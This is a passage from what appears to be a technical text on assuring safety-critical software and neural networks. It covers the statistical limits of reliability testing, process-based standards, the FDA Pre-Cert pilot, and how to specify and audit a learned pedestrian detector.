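| Testing rule, 95% confidence | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | Running without a failure | 342,000 |
| Butler and Finelli | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | Average wait for the first failure | 1,141,550 |
| Butler and Finelli | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 | Average wait for the first failure | 114,155 |

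Butler and Finelli's failure rate is ten times lower because they spread a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours. They also calculate an average wait, without a confidence level. For their failure rate, the testing rule would require about 3.4 million years of testing with one copy.

Their average wait is too short for a useful test. In an appendix, they consider testers who stop at the first failure and accept a 5% risk of rejecting a good system. These testers would have a more than 50% chance of accepting a system ten times less reliable than required. Waiting for three failures would reduce that chance to about 2%, but even with 10,000 copies the test would take 342 years on average.

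Habli and colleagues cite 114,155 years as the time needed to establish a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. This figure matches the average time a single copy would run before failing at that rate, but it includes no margin for confidence. The testing rule adds one, which makes the required time three times as long.

Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem from the observer's beliefs. The observer starts with an opinion about the failure rate and revises it with Bayes' theorem as the system runs. If the observer knows nothing useful beforehand and the system runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

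t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half. After a billion hours without a failure, the observer can give only even odds that the system will run for another billion. Under the testing rule, the same billion hours would support a claim of one failure in a billion hours with about 63% confidence.

Littlewood and Strigini's method also shows that prior knowledge helps little unless it is already very strong. Suppose an observer wants even odds of a million hours without a failure but will test for only a thousand. They calculate that the observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing begins. The test then adds almost nothing, and someone has to justify the belief by other means.

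### Attempts to get round the limit

Developers correct faults as they find them, so a program usually improves during testing. A reliability growth model extends the trend in past failures to predict how reliable the latest version will be. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. One program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one bug was removed to 0.0008 after six were. On the generous assumption that this trend would hold perfectly, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last of these would take some 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the same calculation gave times from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

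Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress is slow because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, and developers remove them. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing one improves the program only slightly. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

Testing at these levels is feasible for a system that rarely receives inputs and that testers can run quickly. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected wait would fall to 1.32 years. An emergency interlock is closer to this case than a flight control system, which processes ten or more inputs a second. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their original argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that faster computers had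 made very extensive simulated testing feasible. But as the number of tests grows, the main doubt shifts to the test equipment and to the method of deciding whether each answer is right, because running more tests won't reveal a kind of failure that the method misses.

Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote of their outputs. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million executions, and their failures are independent. Two versions would fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, the system would fail roughly once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, its chance of failing in a given hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

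Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. An input that one version mishandles is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to mishandle it too.

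Experiments of this kind can expose dependence in fairly unreliable programs, but they cannot rule it out in very reliable ones. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours. After 100 years of testing, the developers would most likely have seen no joint failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would expect the system to fail only about once in 3 billion hours.

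A developer's record with earlier products offers little more. Littlewood and Strigini suppose that a method has succeeded in all n projects that used it, and that the observer had no prior opinion of it. The chance that it will succeed again is then (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a chance of about 8% that the next product will fall short. Assuming ten successes is generous, because success here means reaching an extremely low failure rate, which hardly anyone has confirmed for earlier products. When Littlewood and Strigini combined a good record with a long test without failures, the result was only slightly better than either alone.

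### Why the standards turned to process

The committee behind the 1985 aviation standard, DO-178A, considered setting numerical limits on software errors but decided against it because it could not trust the results of existing methods enough for certification. Littlewood and Strigini found the same position in the 1992 draft of DO-178B. They described it as requiring a very low failure probability and then, since nobody could prove that a product had achieved it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification".

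By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini had seen people use their argument to defend DO-178B, the standard they had criticised. The defenders reasoned that if nobody can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, DO-178B was right not to demand it. Littlewood and Strigini replied that a calculation that reveals weak grounds for confidence is useful, because the people responsible for a system can then decide whether to accept the risk. They could set a less strict requirement for the early years of service, keep the system out of use, or redesign its surroundings so that less depends on the software. British nuclear inspectors had chosen the last option in draft guidance from 1991, which already contained the limit of one failure in 10,000 demands.

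Their reply seems right about what the public should know, but it doesn't give an aircraft certifier a new way to measure reliability. Butler and Finelli saw the same choice between relaxing the requirement and giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, and found neither option very appealing.

IEC 61508 is less consistent. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validation at SIL 4, but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Ladkin and Littlewood note that the standard attaches a reliability figure to a safety function but does not require developers to show that the software meets its share of that figure. They knew of very few cases in which developers had shown this adequately to an assessor, though they think doing so should be routine.

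Habli and colleagues report that statistical testing before release can generally support modest claims, of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. At 95% confidence, demonstrating 10⁻³ takes about four months of failure-free running and 10⁻⁴ takes about three and a half years, though running several copies at once can shorten the wait. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that standards are unlikely to explicitly require developers to measure reliability, because measurement is unlikely to be practical in every case. A developer who only follows the standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk where measurement is possible.

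Littlewood and Strigini object to treating 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ as a universal limit, although people often cite their paper as the source of one. How much anyone can show depends on the system, the evidence they can collect about it and the money available for testing. A nuclear protection system of a few lines of code differs greatly from a national air traffic control network.

### Does a better process produce fewer failures?

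Integrity levels can stand in for measured failure rates only if software built to the more demanding levels fails less often. Redmill, quoted by Habli and colleagues, wrote in 2000 that IEC 61508 assigns methods to each level based on value judgements about what would support a reasonable claim. In his view, developers can choose good methods and follow them carefully and still not achieve the failure rate set for that level. His objection is to the logic of the standard, and it does not show that the methods are ineffective.

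McDermid concluded in 2001 that the evidence did not support the assumption that the processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates. He considered the assumption questionable at the very least, but said that his assessment could not be conclusive. A fair comparison would be hard because software at the highest levels usually does a different job from software at lower levels, under different conditions and with different people watching for failures.

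Habli and colleagues cite case studies by Shooman (1996) which suggest that some software has failed less than once in 10 million hours of service. Operators could collect enough evidence to support that rate, but only after release, which is too late to inform the decision to release the software. For example, a thousand installations that each run for 3,000 hours a year accumulate 30 million hours in ten years. By the testing rule, that is enough to support the rate at 95% confidence if nobody sees a failure. Such records show that software can be very reliable, but without a comparison group they cannot establish which part of the process made it so.

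A good record can also end abruptly. Littlewood and Strigini cite the Bell system's telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini still found little hard evidence that the practices recommended for critical software improve the chances of success. Developers had been using the practices for years, but the profession had not documented the results. For instance, nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that developers had "proved" turned out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what reliability an assessor could claim for a system because its developers had followed the practices for its safety integrity level.

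They suggest that good practice supports a different kind of claim, that a program may have no faults at all, because reviews, proofs and careful design aim to keep faults out. These practices provide little evidence of how often the program will fail if some faults remain. The two kinds of evidence can be combined. Suppose an assessor could justify a 90% chance that the interlock has no faults, and knew that a faulty one would fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The overall chance of failure on a demand would then be at most one in 10,000. To justify the 90%, however, the assessor would need the missing records of how often such practices succeed.

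### From confidence in the work to a claim about the product

Habli and colleagues argue that failure rates and confidence in a development process concern different kinds of uncertainty, a problem that more data on processes would only partly solve. A failure rate describes chance in the world, such as how often the inputs that trigger a fault will turn up, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. Confidence in a process concerns epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of what people know. Checking the development records can change what an assessor knows about a program without changing how often it will fail.

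Habli and colleagues see a large inductive gap between "the developers followed the process" and "the software fails less than once in a billion hours". The premises of an inductive argument make its conclusion more probable but do not guarantee it, so every statement about the process can be true and the claimed failure rate still false. They accept that nearly all safety arguments are inductive, but object that the standards leave the inference from process to failure rate unstated, so nobody has to defend it.

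Habli and colleagues' remedy is to write out an argument about the product. For the air-to-air missile mentioned in the last section, the argument starts from a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on a premature launch. Using two different interlock components lowers the failure rate itself, while testing and analysing each component only increases confidence in that rate. Habli and colleagues want the developers to mark where the argument changes from failure rates to confidence, and to justify that the confidence there is high enough for the rate.

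The design can reduce what each component has to achieve, though Habli and colleagues admit that giving each one a precise figure is problematic. If the limit were a probability per demand and the components failed independently, each could fail about once in 7,000 demands. Testers could check that with about 21,000 failure-free demands. But Knight and Leveson's experiment gives strong reason to doubt that programs fail independently. The developers would have to explain why one mistake, perhaps a misunderstood requirement, could not make both components fail, and this question might never come up if they were asked only for process records.

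The remedy does not produce a failure rate, and people still have to judge whether the confidence is sufficient. Habli and colleagues say that this judgement will always be subjective and that the developers and the assessor need to agree on it. However, the remedy lets an assessor point to a weak step and ask for better evidence there. The engineers responsible for the whole system also learn something about the hazard, whereas from a certificate of compliance they would learn only that the software team had followed the rules.

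### Appraising the firm instead of the product

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried relying much more on process evidence. It normally reviews medical devices one by one before they go on sale. The FDA thought that its rules, which date from 1976, did not suit software because developers revise it so often. In 2017 it launched a pilot programme called Software Precertification, or Pre-Cert. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, FDA official O'Leary said the aim was to make better use of what the agency could learn "about an organization, rather than just about a product".

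Under the plan, the agency would assess a firm's culture of quality and its ability to develop safe software. A firm that did well could bring some devices to market after a shorter review or none, and would monitor how they performed in use. RAPS reported that the nine participants were Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily, and that FDA staff visited each for two days. The agency limited the group to nine because a federal agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget to put the same questions to ten or more parties.

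FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes two kinds of test. In the retrospective tests, staff revisited submissions the agency had already reviewed and considered whether a summary of the firm's appraisal could replace some of the usual software documents. In the prospective tests, the agency planned to compare its normal review of new devices with "mock" packages that contained the appraisal and a shorter review. Every real submission still went through the traditional process, so no device reached patients based on an appraisal alone.

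In the retrospective tests, a short summary of the appraisal raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had never seen an appraisal. The FDA concluded that reviewers should get either a bare statement that the firm had qualified, with no further review of the appraisal, or a detailed report that they could examine in relation to the specific device. With the bare statement, the reviewer has to trust the appraisal completely. The detailed report is closer to what Habli and colleagues recommend, because the reviewer can ask how the firm's methods affect the evidence for that device.

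The prospective tests had too few devices because the agency could draw on only nine firms and had limited the formal trial to De Novo, a route for new types of device with no equivalent already on the market. Any special conditions it set for a participant's device would also have applied to equivalent devices from firms outside the pilot. The agency could not compel participants to provide extra information, and what they volunteered was hard to put into a consistent form.

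In September 2022 the FDA ended the pilot and concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement" under its existing powers. It still considered the idea promising, said the appraisals had taught it much about how firms develop software, and asked for new legislation. Silverman, who formerly ran the FDA's device compliance work, also argues in *Digital Health Precertification* that the concept deserves a second look and more support from Congress.

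The legal obstacles were real, but removing them would not show whether firms with high appraisal scores make safer devices. To find out, the agency would have to record each firm's score in advance and then compare failures and injuries across many devices, including those from firms with low scores.

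## Specifying behaviour that is to be learned

Every count of successful tests in the last section depended on a tester who could recognise a failure. This is easy for the ship's engine interlock, because requirement R7 gives the right answer for every combination of oil pressure, engine speed and stop button. People usually train a system because they cannot write a requirement like R7. An assessor of such a system has only part of a specification to compare it with, and must find out what the developers are using in place of the rest.

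### What the developers can write about a pedestrian

Suppose a company is building an automated shuttle bus for a town centre, with a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians in its path. The developers can specify that the detector must work at distances up to 40 metres, by day and under street lighting, and in rain though not necessarily in snow. They can also specify how often it may miss somebody. They can decide many borderline cases too, for instance that a person in a wheelchair counts as a pedestrian but a person riding a bicycle does not.

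Programmers cannot write a rule that uses the brightness of each pixel to decide correctly whether any given image shows a pedestrian. The pedestrian may be a child half hidden by a parked van, or somebody in a dark coat against a dark wall. The rule must also exclude images such as a life-size poster of a footballer. People get most of these cases right at a glance but cannot explain how in enough detail for a programmer to turn the explanation into code.

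In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe calls a specification "actionable" if engineers can refine it from the requirements into a precise statement of what the system must do. The statement has the form "if ψ holds before the system runs, φ must hold when it finishes". For the interlock, φ is R7, from which an assessor can deduce what would count as wrong behaviour. Goodloe asks what, other than many gigabytes of examples, would specify a hummingbird or a cardinal for a classifier of bird photographs.

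The examples therefore serve as part of the specification. A person labels each image "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and the tester later compares the network's answer with that label. If the people labelling the images regularly overlook pedestrians behind railings, the network may learn to overlook them too, and it will then pass its tests because the test labels contain the same mistake. The same problem arises when a tester and a programmer misread R7 in the same way, but an assessor can check their interpretation against the text of R7.

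The error function also contains requirements. An ordinary sum of errors counts every example equally. If the developers have 10,000 images of adults in daylight and 100 of children at dusk, training can reduce the total most easily by improving on the adults. Paven warns that data may be scarcest where the system needs to be most accurate, and suggests giving those examples more weight. A weight of 100 on each image of a child would make the two groups count equally. Choosing that weight is a decision about safety, though it may appear only as a number in a training script.

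Some trained systems have a full specification because they replace something engineers already know how to build. Goodloe's example is ACAS Xu, which warns of aircraft collisions and recommends manoeuvres. Engineers can use what they know about building such a system conventionally to check a trained version. In other cases, they can specify safe behaviour for the equipment around the network. An autopilot can check during flight that it has stayed inside a permitted area, and the shuttle's developers could limit its speed beside parked vehicles regardless of the detector's output.

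Even for perception, engineers can specify a few properties exactly. One is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input x₀ must not change the network's answer N(x₀):

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ, N(x) = N(x₀)

Here δ sets how large a change the requirement covers. Automated tools can check whether small networks meet it. The property is worth having, but it does not define what counts as a pedestrian. A detector that overlooks the child in x₀ still satisfies the formula if it also overlooks the child in every slightly altered copy.

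### Where the trace stops

An assessor could follow R7 to one line of code and the tests that exercise it. Another requirement might be that the shuttle's detector recognise a pedestrian 40 metres away at dusk. The assessor can follow this to a request for dusk images at that distance, the images the developers collected, the training run that used them and the detector's results on other dusk images. But no particular weight in the network implements the requirement. The same weights help produce the answers for noon and for dusk. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that developers can make few direct links between requirements and implementation because people cannot interpret the weights.

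Tracing behaviour back to a requirement is harder still. The interlock's assessor found an unauthorised maintenance override because its code traced to no requirement. A detector can also learn behaviour that nobody requested, such as relying on the sight of a pavement and ignoring people in the middle of the road, but an assessor cannot point to a separate piece of the network that produces it. Testing will reveal this reliance only if somebody includes images of people in the middle of the road.

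If the company decides that the detector must also recognise people on electric scooters, it will probably retrain the network. Retraining may change any of the weights, so the developers have to show again that the detector meets its old requirements, including the one about dusk. In a conventional program, the trace would show which modules the new requirement affects and which tests to repeat.

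In April 2021 two aviation standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, published a joint statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. It reviews the standards for approving safety-critical airborne and ground systems, assesses whether they suit machine learning, and sets out what a new standard would need. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, report its conclusion that the traditional methods do not give enough confidence on their own.

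Several of the concerns arise from the missing specification. The existing standards do not provide for requirements in the form of data, and data-driven development disrupts the usual ways of capturing requirements, tracing them and representing the design. Gaps in the training data can produce unintended behaviour, which engineers find harder to predict and detect than in ordinary software. The statement also raises the problem of integrating a network with conventional equipment, which has to allow for the statistical uncertainty in the network's outputs.

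Developers can partly remedy this by tracing the network's history. Under EASA's guidance, they document every step from collecting the raw data to delivering the model, so that they can later find out how they produced a given version. If the detector starts missing people in yellow raincoats, they may be able to trace the fault to a badly labelled batch of images. These records are useful evidence about the process, but they cannot replace the link from a requirement to the part of the product that meets it.

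### What belongs in the specification

An assessor can begin with the system's intended function. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking what task the system supports, which decisions or actions it may influence, and what it should not be used for. The shuttle's detector might be intended to trigger braking but not to count visitors for the town council. Developers of a general-purpose model cannot list its tasks in advance.

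The assessor then needs the operating domain, the declared conditions under which the system is meant to work. Paven recommends giving the type and range of every input where possible, but cautions that a list of ranges can describe far too large a domain. An engine may run at 500 to 2,000 revolutions a minute and burn 10 to 100 litres of fuel an hour, yet never run at the highest speed with the lowest consumption. The developers may have no data on such a combination because it is impossible or because they failed to record it, and the specification should make clear which.

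Paven's list of minimum contents also includes a plain-language definition of each output and the largest acceptable error, which can differ across the domain. One of his examples permits error bars of 1% of the predicted value above 100 °C and 5% elsewhere. An error bar is a range around a prediction that should contain the true value with a stated probability. Developers should also identify the inputs and outputs that could put the equipment into an unsafe state, and specify the required speed, the integrity level, and any checks the system must make on its own inputs.

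The developers can also specify some properties that they know in advance. A handwritten "w" remains a "w" wherever it appears on the page, so its position must not affect the answer. The developers can build this in by centring each character before the network receives it, and the assessor can test it exactly. Each such property leaves less for the examples to define.

### From a hazard rate to a tolerated miss rate

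Nabney and colleagues advise deriving the minimum performance from safety arguments and a cost-benefit analysis. Paven considered translating equipment failures into limits on network outputs one of the main practical difficulties, especially where the outputs pass through other functions first. The shuttle example illustrates this translation. All the figures below are invented, and a real developer would have to justify each one.

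| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Tolerated rate of collisions with pedestrians | 1 in 1 million operating hours |
| Share of that rate allowed for missed detections | One fifth, or 2 in 10 million hours |
| Encounters in which the shuttle must brake for a pedestrian | 1 in 10 hours |
| Chance that a back-up radar also misses, given that the camera has missed | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of a collision if neither detects the pedestrian | 1 in 10 |

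The remaining four fifths of the tolerated rate cover brake failures, computer crashes and everything else. If m is the chance that the camera and its network miss the pedestrian during an encounter, the rate of collisions from missed detections is the product of the encounter rate, m and the last two chances in the table. The developers need

0.1 × m × 0.01 × 0.1 ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁷, which gives m ≤ 2 × 10⁻³

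The detector may therefore miss at most one pedestrian in 500 encounters. By the testing rule from the last section, the developers could claim with 95% confidence that it meets this limit after about 1,500 independent encounters without a miss.

The result depends on the assumptions. On a busy street with one encounter an hour, the tolerated miss rate falls to one in 5,000. The radar figure must apply to encounters in which the camera has failed, and these are likely to be difficult for the radar too, since a parked van can hide a child from both. If the radar then misses one in ten instead of one in 100, the tolerated miss rate on the busy street falls to one in 50,000. The specification should therefore state the number of encounters and the radar's performance alongside the target.

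The developers also have to say whether the target applies to each image or to each encounter with a pedestrian. Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and the shuttle has one second in which to notice the pedestrian, so one detection in ten images is enough. If misses in successive images were independent, the network could miss the pedestrian in 54% of images and still meet the target, because 0.54 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.002. If it either recognised a given pedestrian in all ten images or in none, the limit would be 0.2% of images. Real images taken a tenth of a second apart are very similar, so the independent figure is far too generous. A target for each image is therefore hard to interpret without evidence on how misses cluster, a problem that a target for each encounter avoids.

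A network that predicts a continuous quantity has no obvious equivalent of a missed pedestrian. Paven proposes counting a failure as undetected when the true value is in the dangerous range but the network's entire error bar is in the normal range. If an engine is in danger above 2,000 revolutions a minute and its true speed is 2,010, a prediction of 1,900 with an error bar of ±50 would be an undetected failure. An error bar of ±150 would reach the dangerous range and raise the alarm. Wider error bars leave fewer failures undetected but raise more false alarms.

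### What each mistake costs

A shuttle that brakes hard for a shadow can throw standing passengers to the floor. The specification therefore has to cover false alarms as well as misses, and state how bad each is. Paven recommends a loss matrix, a table that assigns a penalty to each kind of wrong classification. In his health screening example, telling a healthy patient that they have cancer is less serious than telling a cancer patient that they are healthy.

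If a missed pedestrian costs M and a false alarm costs F, the shuttle should brake when the expected cost of carrying on is higher than that of braking. With p as the probability that a pedestrian is present, this means

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the shuttle should brake whenever the probability exceeds 1%. People who understand the accidents need to choose that ratio together with the people who train the network. The rule also assumes that the network's probabilities are right, so the developers have to test them.

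A single accuracy figure would be almost useless here. The camera takes 360,000 images in ten hours, and under the assumptions above only about ten of them show a pedestrian for whom the shuttle must brake. A detector that never reported anybody would classify 99.997% of the images correctly. The specification needs separate limits for misses and unnecessary stops, such as one miss in 500 encounters and one unnecessary emergency stop in 100 hours. If every false alarm makes the shuttle brake, the second limit allows only one false alarm in 3.6 million images.

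### Data requirements and the review after feasibility

The operating domain also determines what data the developers need. Three kinds of lighting, wet and dry weather, four bands of distance and three degrees of concealment give the shuttle's detector 72 combinations of conditions. The specification should state how many examples of each the developers will collect, from how many places, and what instructions the labellers will follow. Rare and dangerous combinations may need more examples than their frequency on the road suggests.

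At this stage nobody knows whether the targets are achievable, so the developers start from the minimum set by the safety argument and train a trial version on part of the problem. Nabney and colleagues say the developers should then review the specification and make it more precise, but that this often does not happen.

Suppose the trial detector misses one pedestrian in 2,000 by day and one in 200 at dusk. The developers could tighten the daytime target to one in 1,500, which would leave a larger margin for other failures. For dusk, they could collect more images, add a sensor or stop running the shuttle at that time. They should not relax the dusk target to one in 200, because the limit of one in 500 came from the hazard analysis and the trial has not made collisions more acceptable. An assessor should be able to see the old and new targets, with the date and reason for each change, and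 check that the developers fixed the final figures before the acceptance tests.

### The sleep monitor

Lloyd's Register and Aston University tried their guidelines on two real projects, and both projects had trouble with the specification. One was Questar, which Oxford University had developed with Oxford Instruments to help clinicians diagnose sleep disorders. It analyses electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Clinicians had classified these by hand in 30-second steps, which took about an hour for one night's sleep. Questar classifies each second of the recording and takes ten seconds to process the whole night. Its network estimates the probabilities of wakefulness, rapid-eye-movement sleep and deep sleep, and the software turns these into a wakefulness score between −1 and 1.

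The assessors thought the work was generally sound. The developers had drawn on 30 years of clinical experience, searched systematically for a suitable network size, and kept scripts for repeating every experiment. They compared Questar with manual classifications on 7,200 test samples and tried it under clinical conditions. Nabney and colleagues call the testing "commendably thorough". But if each sample was one second long, they amount to two hours of sleep, and because one second of sleep is much like the next, they provide far less evidence than 7,200 independent cases would.

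The functional specification was written early in the project, but it contained no numerical targets for accuracy or timing, and the main developer told the assessors that the team had not found it very useful. The developers set performance targets only at the end, and agreed afterwards that earlier ones would have helped. A target chosen after the results are known is unlikely to reveal a failure. The assessors could establish how closely Questar agreed with clinicians, but had no earlier target to help them judge whether this was close enough.

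To choose that figure, the developers would have had to decide what a correct answer was. According to Paven, 80% agreement between two clinicians counted as very good. A target of 95% agreement with one clinician could therefore reward a network for copying that person's habits. A better target might have compared Questar's disagreements with several clinicians to those clinicians' disagreements with each other.

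Nobody had asked the clinicians how serious each kind of misclassification would be. The developers had made that choice implicitly by training the network on equal numbers of examples from each class, instead of the proportions in a real night, and not correcting its probabilities afterwards. They told the assessors that this was meant to act as a loss matrix, but the documents did not mention it. Suppose, in a simplified case with two classes, that a patient is awake for a tenth of the night and a network trained on equal numbers gives a 50% probability of wakefulness. The corrected probability is 10%. Using the uncorrected 50% as the dividing line therefore treats a missed awakening as nine times as bad as a false one. That ratio may be sensible, but a clinician should have chosen it.

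The developers had constructed error bars, but these did not generalise well to new data, so a narrow error bar did not mean the answer was reliable. They also knew that Questar tended to classify unfamiliar data as wakefulness, yet the finished product had no check for unfamiliar inputs. It could therefore mistake an unfamiliar signal for an awakening without warning the clinician. Nobody had tested how much the readings varied between types of EEG recorder, or between recorders of the same type. The training data came only from healthy young women, because the developers believed that age, sex and health did not affect the relevant features of the EEG.

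Paven says that the developers at first regarded Questar as a research project with little bearing on safety, which may help explain these omissions. He disagreed with them about its bearing on safety. People with sleep disorders are often drowsy during the day, and a patient whose disorder goes undetected may fall asleep at the wheel. A hazard analysis that identified this risk would have given the developers a reason to set a limit on missed disorders. The published accounts also disagree about the type of network in the product. Nabney and colleagues name radial basis function networks, while Paven says that the developers rejected these as too slow and used multi-layer perceptrons.

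### The engine controller

In the other project, which was at an earlier stage, Aston University and the French manufacturer SAGEM were developing a system to help control a car engine. They had shown only that the idea worked on part of the problem. A conventional controller looks up the ignition timing and the amount of fuel in tables, according to speed, load, temperature and other measurements. To fill the tables, engineers run the engine in a steady state and adjust it until they are satisfied. They typically divide each input into 16 bands and leave many combinations untested, and the controller fills the gaps by drawing straight lines between the measured points. The network was to replace these lines with a smooth surface.

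The developers had identified their main objectives but had not fully specified the required performance or ranked the objectives. The ranking matters because the best setting for power may be poor for emissions, economy or the way the car drives. An engineer who tunes the engine by hand compromises between these objectives at every point in the table. If the developers train a network to reproduce the table without writing down the priorities, they copy the engineer's compromises without knowing what they were. The assessor then cannot tell whether a departure from the table is an error or an improvement. Nabney and colleagues add that the order of priority strongly influences the choice of error function.

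The developers had also assumed that the measurement noise followed a normal distribution with the same spread everywhere. This justified the usual error function, the sum of squared errors, because under that assumption the weights that minimise the sum are the ones that make the observed data most probable. Nobody had tested the assumption or examined how much the network depended on it.

Such an assumption can be wrong without making the overall results look bad. Suppose the standard deviation of the noise is 1 degree of ignition timing in half the measurements and 3 degrees in the other half. A model that assumes a constant spread will estimate about 2.2 degrees, and its error bars of two standard deviations will be ±4.5 degrees. They should contain 95% of the measurements. They contain about 93% overall, which seems acceptable, but only about 86% in the noisy half. If the noisy half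 is high speed and heavy load, the error bars are too narrow in the conditions where bad timing can damage the engine.

The records were less orderly than those for the finished product. Findings from the early data analysis were scattered through notebooks, and the assessors had difficulty tracing features of the design to the requirements. A good report would have solved this problem, which was separate from the opacity of the weights. Overall, Nabney and colleagues found a high technical standard, with particularly careful work on the error bars, and conformity with the guidelines that was good for such an early project.

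### Were these faults temporary?

Nabney and colleagues gave three explanations for the weak specifications. Developers could not predict performance and then neglected to review their targets, no standard defined what a neural network's specification should contain, and many developers were academics without the habits of a commercial software house. Nabney and colleagues believed the problems were temporary and arose because the technology was new. They also pointed out that plenty of conventional software is badly specified and documented.

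This is convincing for most of what the assessors found. The Questar team could have set targets earlier, asked clinicians about costs and compared EEG recorders with the methods of 1996. The lack of standards was also partly temporary. EASA published detailed guidance in March 2024, proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and published a further draft of its guidance in June 2026. Today, an assessor would have much firmer grounds for complaint about a safety-related project without numerical targets.

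The comparison with conventional software is weaker. If the interlock's developers had lost R7, an assessor could read the line of code, work out what it does and ask an engineer whether that is right. Nobody can recover the shuttle's requirements from its weights if its developers lose them. Even a very disciplined team cannot write a complete description of a pedestrian. EASA still warns in the September 2026 conference paper that learned behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by breaking requirements down from the system to its parts.

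Aviation's restrictions on trained systems are consistent with specification being a lasting problem. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first exclude trained components at Levels A and B, where failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. SAE and EUROCAE were preparing a standard, then due in mid-2026, whose first release was to cover only Levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for the higher levels. Specification may not be the only reason for the restrictions, since EASA also cites limited experience and a lack of accepted assurance methods. It intends to revisit the limits as methods improve.

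In an early American project, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, and agreed with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, on how to show compliance with the rules. The project suggests that approval is easiest for functions like this one. It was at Level D, the pilot made the decision, and the network replaced an existing algorithm that needed more computing power, so engineers had another way to work out the right answer. Goodloe recommends focusing on applications like this, for which people can write an actionable specification. For perception, he hopes that mathematicians will find ways to extract a specification from the data, but he describes this as basic research.

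The FAA has also objected that the draft standard from SAE and EUROCAE emphasizes the development process too much and the finished system too little. It wants applicants to write requirements for measurable characteristics of the trained model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. These requirements restore much of the product assessment, because an assessor can compare each measurement with a limit the developers set beforehand. But the FAA defines one of these characteristics, precision, as how closely the model's output agrees with the expected output in the data, so if the people who labelled the shuttle's images overlooked the child behind the van, a detector that also overlooks the child will score well.

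## Auditing the data and the training

If the labellers of the shuttle's images made the same mistake in both the training and the test data, a test score cannot reveal it. An assessor therefore has to examine how the developers produced the data and trained the network before relying much on the score. The table lists the records to ask for, in the order of the work. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, and the same seed always gives the same sequence of numbers.

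| Step | Record to ask for | How a fault would show |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Source, date, place and camera for each image | Nearly all the dusk images come from one street |
| Labelling | Instructions, names of labellers, results of a second labelling | The second group marks pedestrians that the first group missed |
| Version control | An identifier for each data file and a log of every change | Repeating the logged changes produces a different file |
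| Splitting | The rule for assigning images to training or testing | Almost identical images turn up in both |
| Representativeness | Number of images for each combination of conditions | Some combinations are nearly empty, or the proportions differ from those on the road |
| Random seeds | The seed behind every random choice | A rerun with the recorded seeds gives a different network |
| Repeated runs | Results from several other seeds | Scores on difficult cases vary widely |
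| Model selection | Every model tried, with its score | The chosen model does much worse on new data |
| Reproducibility | Code, settings, software versions and hardware | Another team cannot match the result within a stated tolerance |

### From the camera to the test set

In its concept paper of March 2024, EASA asks developers to write requirements for their data, covering accuracy, resolution, origin and relevance to the period of use. It also lists errors to look for, such as taking all the data from one source or using different cameras in development and in service. Suppose the shuttle company films from the roof of a car, but the shuttle's own camera sits a metre lower behind a windscreen. The collection would be unsuitable even if every image were sharp and correctly labelled. The assessor would probably discover this from the list of cameras.

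To check the labels, the assessor can ask a second group to label a sample without seeing the first group's answers. Suppose the first group marks 900 pedestrians, the second marks 880, and 840 of them are the same people. The first group has missed at least 40. The second group found 840 of the first group's 900, or about 93%, so its 880 imply a total of about 943, three more than the 940 the groups found between them. This estimate may be too low, because it assumes that the groups miss people independently, and a child behind a van is hard for both to see. Knight and Leveson found a similar lack of independence in the failures of programs written by separate teams.

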